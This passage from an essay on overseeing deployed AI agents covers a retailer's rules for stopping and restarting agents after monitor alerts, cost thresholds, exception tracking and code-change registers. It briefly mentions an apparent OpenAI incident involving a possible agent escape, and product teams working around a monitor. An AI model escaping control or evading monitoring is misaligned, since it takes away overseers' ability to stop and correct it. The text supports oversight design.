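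A central safety team that bears none of the stopping cost has the opposite fault. Its *C* is zero, so its threshold is zero and it will stop the agent for any alert that could be real. Suppose it receives 100 alerts a month, each with a 0.2% chance of being real. Stopping every time would waste about $5 million a month to prevent an expected loss of $1 million. The product teams would also have good reason to look for ways around the monitor.

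Charging the refund team for the whole loss would not solve this, because a team with a budget of $2 million cannot pay $5 million. The incident-response lead therefore decides, based on the costs to the whole company. Central safety estimates *L* and the product team estimates *C*, both well before any alert. Compliance later compares these estimates with the actual costs of incidents and needless stops. A stop that followed the rule should not count against the person who ordered it, even if the alert was false.

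The lead should also write down the estimated probability and the reason for the decision. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident for including no employee's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether the responders who advised against stopping in June thought an escape was unlikely or thought stopping would be too disruptive. OpenAI would need better monitoring to correct the first mistake and a different way of weighing disruption to correct the second.

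By Saturday afternoon the bank has confirmed that it closed thousands of accounts, and a sample of the refunds shows that they went to the right customers. Incident response reports this to the refund team's lead and central safety, who agree to lift the block.

### How the division could fail, and how to notice

The retailer needs figures that do not depend on what its teams choose to report. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that one of the shuttle programme's databases recorded foam strikes only if NASA had declared them in-flight anomalies, which hid how common they were. The measures below should come from payment records and tool logs wherever possible.

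**Some rules may be too vague to enforce.** If a floor rule banned "unreasonable" payments, no auditor could prove a breach. Knight had written procedures for reviewing its controls, but the SEC found that staff disagreed about whether some of them required an evaluation or only a list. The retailer could give the same 20 past cases to five people from different groups and ask whether a rule applied to each. If they disagree on more than two or three, central safety should rewrite the rule. Central safety should also count how many floor rules have a test designed to break them. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check its own controls in this way. Some rules, such as one against misleading customers, will still need judgement. It helps to record why these rules exist, as the US Navy's reactor programme does for every technical requirement.

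**Exceptions that become permanent.** If central safety grants 40 exceptions a month and they last a month on average, about 40 should be in force at any time. If the count keeps rising, central safety is granting more exceptions or letting them last longer. Product teams could hide a permanent exception by applying for a new one each time the old one ends, so the retailer should treat consecutive exceptions to the same rule as one and measure its total age. After a second renewal, the head of central safety should change the rule or end the exception. If 25 of the 40 products need the same exception, the rule is probably wrong.

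**Actions can change without anyone reclassifying them.** Knight's engineers reused an old switch for a new purpose, and a register that stored only the switch's name would have shown no change. The retailer's register should therefore record the version of the code behind each tool. If the payments team rewrites the refund function, every agent that uses it goes back for review. The retailer can measure how many days pass between such a change and the new entry, and how many calls in the payment logs match no entry. Microsoft asks its teams to think through "unsupported uses", meaning foreseeable uses that they did not design or evaluate a system for. The refund team could list such uses of its function and search the logs for them.

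Some changes happen outside the company. Suppose the retailer's bank starts settling refunds in seconds instead of two days. The retailer's code is the same, but its staff can no longer cancel a mistaken refund before the money leaves. A rise in failed cancellations would reveal this, as would a yearly check of each entry.

If staff apply the 1% threshold correctly, fewer than three of every 300 alerts they dismiss should turn out to be real, on average. A consistently higher rate would suggest that they are stopping agents too late. A run of 300 stops without one real problem would suggest that they are stopping agents too readily, because there would be at most a 5% chance of such a run if every alert that led to a stop had at least a 1% chance of being real. The retailer should also check who uses the power to stop. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee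 could halt an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board found that this was not true in practice. If only incident response has stopped an agent in the past year, an unannounced drill would show whether anyone else knows how to ask for a stop.

**Disputes over restart.** Central safety loses little while an agent is off, so it may be too slow to approve a restart. It should have four hours to tell the product lead what evidence it needs, after which the product lead can take the dispute to the chief operating officer. The retailer should track how long agents stay off after engineers have fixed the fault, and how often the same fault returns within 30 days. Central safety is probably asking for too much evidence if agents stay off for a long time and faults almost never return, and too little if agents restart quickly and the same faults keep coming back.
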